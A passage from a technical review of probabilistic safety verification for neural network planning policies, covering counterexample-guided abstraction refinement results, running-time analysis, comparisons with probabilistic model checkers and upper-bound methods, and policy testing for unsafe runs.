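| 8 blocks, ignoring costs, 16 | no | [0.95, 1] | 454 | 0% | tens |
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs, 64 | yes | [0.95, 1] | 9,630 | 100% | hundreds of thousands |
| Transport, 32 | yes | [0.1, 1] | not finished | 21% | fewer than ten |

Apart from rounding, the interval [0.37, 0.41] means that the policy is safe if the limit p is at least 0.41 and unsafe if p is below 0.37. By contrast, [0.1, 1] shows only that the policy is unsafe for limits below 0.1. From the worst start state, it might fail anywhere from one time in ten to every time. All four Transport instances and six of the eight 8-puzzle instances ended with this interval. The other six unfinished runs were all on Blocksworld, and five of them produced intervals narrower than 0.3.

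An interval can be narrow even when the abstraction is imprecise. In 10 of the 16 finished runs, the lower bound reached 0.95 or more while the upper bound still rounded to 1. For these policies, the loop had confirmed very probable sets of unsafe paths but ruled out almost nothing.

The loop found an upper bound below 1 on only nine instances, all Blocksworld with four or six blocks. The lowest bound was 0.19, so the experiments do not show whether the method can prove that failures are rare. Marzari and colleagues list improbable failures over long runs among the open problems in verifying learned policies, because worst-case methods either miss them or greatly overestimate them.

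### Where the time goes

Analyzing counterexamples took more than half the time on six instances, and five of those runs did not finish. The number of paths was a common cause. On eight instances, the verifier collected a set of more than 10,000 paths, and six of those runs did not finish.

Such large sets arise when the individual paths are very improbable, and each path needs its own transition query. On every instance, the largest set occurred while the sum was still no greater than p, so the cut-off on improbable paths did not affect its size. A more exact joint check would not have made the set smaller either, because that check runs after the paths are collected. Vinzent and colleagues suggest compact descriptions that each represent many paths.

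On Transport, the largest sets had fewer than ten paths, and almost all of the analysis time went into checking whether the policy follows individual paths. But the whole analysis took at most 21% of the running time, and building and searching the abstraction took the rest, so faster path checks alone would have saved at most about a fifth of the time. The verifier could also test each set exactly with at most 126 joint checks, the number of ways to choose four paths from nine. Each check could still be slow, because it needs several copies of the network.

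The six unfinished 8-puzzle runs spent almost no time on counterexamples, so building and searching the abstraction was the main cost there too.

These percentages leave out some of the time lost to missed sets, because the extra rounds of building and searching the abstraction do not count as counterexample analysis. In the 16 finished runs, misses can only have added time, because the bounds still came close enough. In the unfinished runs, misses may also have kept the lower bound down. Without a count of the misses, it is unknown how many of the wide intervals they caused.

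With the same predicates, building the probabilistic abstraction took only slightly longer than building one that treats every outcome as a worst-case choice. Vinzent and colleagues presume this is because each operator has only a few outcomes.

The applicability filter made a much larger difference. Nine of the 13 runs with a filter did not finish, compared with 7 of the 19 without one. For twelve combinations of task, costs and network size, the researchers tested policies both with and without the filter:

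- In five, neither run finished.
- In four, only the run without the filter finished.
- In three, both finished, but the run with the filter took about 4, 7 and 9 times as long.

The filter was also in use on six of the eight instances with more than 10,000 paths, possibly because runs continue where they would otherwise get stuck and so have more ways to reach an unsafe state eventually. As in the 2024 experiments, part of the difference may come from the policy's changed behaviour rather than from harder queries.

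### Searching for bounds or testing one limit

A user who needs a verdict for only one limit can keep p fixed, which is sometimes much faster, especially if the limit is far above the true probability. For the four-block policy with the interval [0.27, 0.28], the loop took 399 seconds to prove the policy safe with p fixed at 0.5, while the incremental version took 1,145 seconds to finish narrowing the interval.

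In other cases, the search for bounds adds little running time. For a four-block policy with 64 neurons per layer and the interval [0.17, 0.19], the incremental version took 7,553 seconds, while tests of single limits took between 7,119 and 7,328 seconds. Running times were similar overall with steps of 0.01 and 0.1 and with a search that began at p = 1.

The incremental version can solve some cases that the loop cannot decide with a fixed limit. With the limit fixed at p = 0.5, the loop with the filter could not decide whether a four-block policy with 32 neurons per layer was safe. The incremental version proved the policy safe for this limit in 2,056 seconds, although it did not finish narrowing the interval, which ended at [0.17, 0.44]. It may have succeeded because the search begins with low limits, so the verifier needs fewer paths for each counterexample and can refine the abstraction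 sooner.

### Comparison with probabilistic model checkers

Vinzent and colleagues also tried five general probabilistic model checkers: Storm, PRISM, Modest, ePMC and PET. None of these tools accepts a neural network directly, so they encoded each network as an automaton that computes the neurons' values in a series of internal steps and then selects the system's action.

ePMC and Modest can store the neurons' values as real numbers. The other three tools do not allow real-valued variables, so the researchers rounded the values and represented them as integers. Because of the rounding, an answer from these three tools does not necessarily apply to the original policy, although the encoding still allows a comparison of speed.

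The researchers tried several configurations, including a version of Storm that refines an abstraction much as probabilistic CEGAR does. Only Storm's explicit engine, which stores states individually, solved any of the 32 instances. It took 180 seconds on the six-block policy that ignores costs, with 16 neurons per layer and no filter. The loop took less than 80 seconds on this policy at all three step sizes, including 0.01.

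The loop works better than these direct encodings, but the comparison does not show how it would perform against a model checker adapted to neural networks. Such a tool could run the network as an ordinary function in each state and avoid the internal steps, but it would still have to handle the enormous number of states.

### Methods that compute only upper bounds

Other probabilistic methods avoid the joint check because they never try to confirm a counterexample. They compute the worst-case probability in an abstraction and refine the abstraction until that probability is low enough or they reach a limit. In the three-path example, such a method could also lower the upper bound to 0.41, but it could not confirm that the policy is unsafe for p = 0.4.

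*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) verifies policies that choose their actions at random. In one state, for example, a policy may brake with probability 0.8 and accelerate with probability 0.2. Each action has one possible outcome, so all the randomness comes from the policy.

These probabilities differ between the states in a group, so each edge of the abstraction has a range of probabilities. A mixed-integer program bounds the network's outputs over the group, and the verifier converts these bounds into probabilities. If a range is too wide, the verifier splits the group. It then follows the abstraction for a fixed number of steps, using the worst values in the ranges, to get an upper bound on the probability of failure within those steps.

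The results depend heavily on the shape of the groups and on how finely the verifier splits them. In one task, a policy must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. Rectangular groups gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure after 30 minutes, while with eight-sided groups the verifier proved after 33 minutes that failure was impossible. For a policy that controls a car's distance from the car ahead over seven steps, the upper bound ranged from 0.031 to 0.62 depending on the settings.

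A high upper bound may therefore come from a coarse abstraction rather than a dangerous policy. Bacci and Parker can also calculate a value using the most favourable probabilities in each range, but they note that this is not necessarily a lower bound. The abstraction may still combine choices that no single run can make.

The verifier also limits the number of steps. Most experiments used the highest number it could handle within three hours, from 6 for balancing a pendulum to 20 for the ball. The loop of Vinzent and colleagues has no such limit because its upper bounds cover runs of any length.

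Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, study networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Their verifier divides the possible states into cells. It uses a neural network solver to find every action the policy might take somewhere in each cell, then assumes the policy could take any of these actions everywhere in the cell. For each random outcome, it also assumes the aircraft enters the most dangerous cell it could reach.

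Both assumptions can only increase the computed probability, so the result is an upper bound. For example, if the policy turns the wrong way in one corner of a cell, the calculation treats that mistake as possible throughout the cell. The verifier can reduce this overestimate by splitting cells where different actions or next cells have very different risks, but it does not check whether a real run can follow the worst choices one after another.

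The model assumes that after any advice to change or limit the climb or descent, the pilot has a 20% chance of mistakenly accelerating the aircraft in the opposite direction. The calculation starts at most 40 seconds before the two aircraft become close horizontally and finds the probability that they will be less than 100 feet apart vertically at that moment.

Katz and colleagues reduced computation time by using small cells only near the policy's decision boundaries. They first evaluated the network at each cell's corners. If its actions differed between corners, they split the cell without calling the solver. Dividing the full state space this way took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 seconds when they split every dimension each time and an estimated 16,000 seconds with the smallest cells everywhere.

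Each network has only four inputs. In the worst case, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method is unsuitable for policies that take images as input.

Vinzent and colleagues did not run these methods on their own tasks, because the methods support continuous variables but not integer ones. The methods also do not allow complicated start conditions or combine random outcomes with worst-case choices between operators. Marzari and colleagues note that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks, which makes it difficult to compare methods that make different assumptions.

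### Testing for real unsafe runs

Policy testing looks for real failures without trying to prove safety. In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) choose a random start state and follow the policy. When an action has several possible outcomes, they favor those that seem closest to an unsafe state. They can also look several steps ahead before choosing.

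The tester runs the policy itself, so every unsafe run it finds is real within the model. If the outcomes have known probabilities, the probability of such a run is a lower bound on the policy's maximum unsafety probability. But Jain and colleagues treat the outcomes as worst-case choices and do not add up the probabilities of different runs.

They also ask whether a different policy could have avoided the failure. They call a state a bug if the policy can fail from there but some other policy would be safe. A fault is a decision that leads from a state where safety is still possible to one where no policy can guarantee it. If a car is about to hit a wall, all the earlier states in the run may be bugs, but the fault could be a single decision to accelerate.

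To find faults, the tester goes backwards along the unsafe run and searches for a safe alternative from each state. The best search method found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost all of those had just one. Most searches for a safe alternative took less than a second. Proving that no alternative exists was sometimes much harder, since this requires ruling out every other policy.

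Policy testing can also look for defects other than unsafe behaviour. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) addresses tests for states from which a policy finds a worse plan than necessary. These tests concern plan quality, so they are not an alternative to the joint check.

Jain and colleagues tried five versions of their search for unsafe runs, each with 1,000 attempts per instance. Choosing outcomes close to an unsafe state found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random, but no version found any in Blocksworld. The Blocksworld policies may have been safe, or the search may have missed their unsafe runs. More attempts could find one, but they could not prove that none exists.
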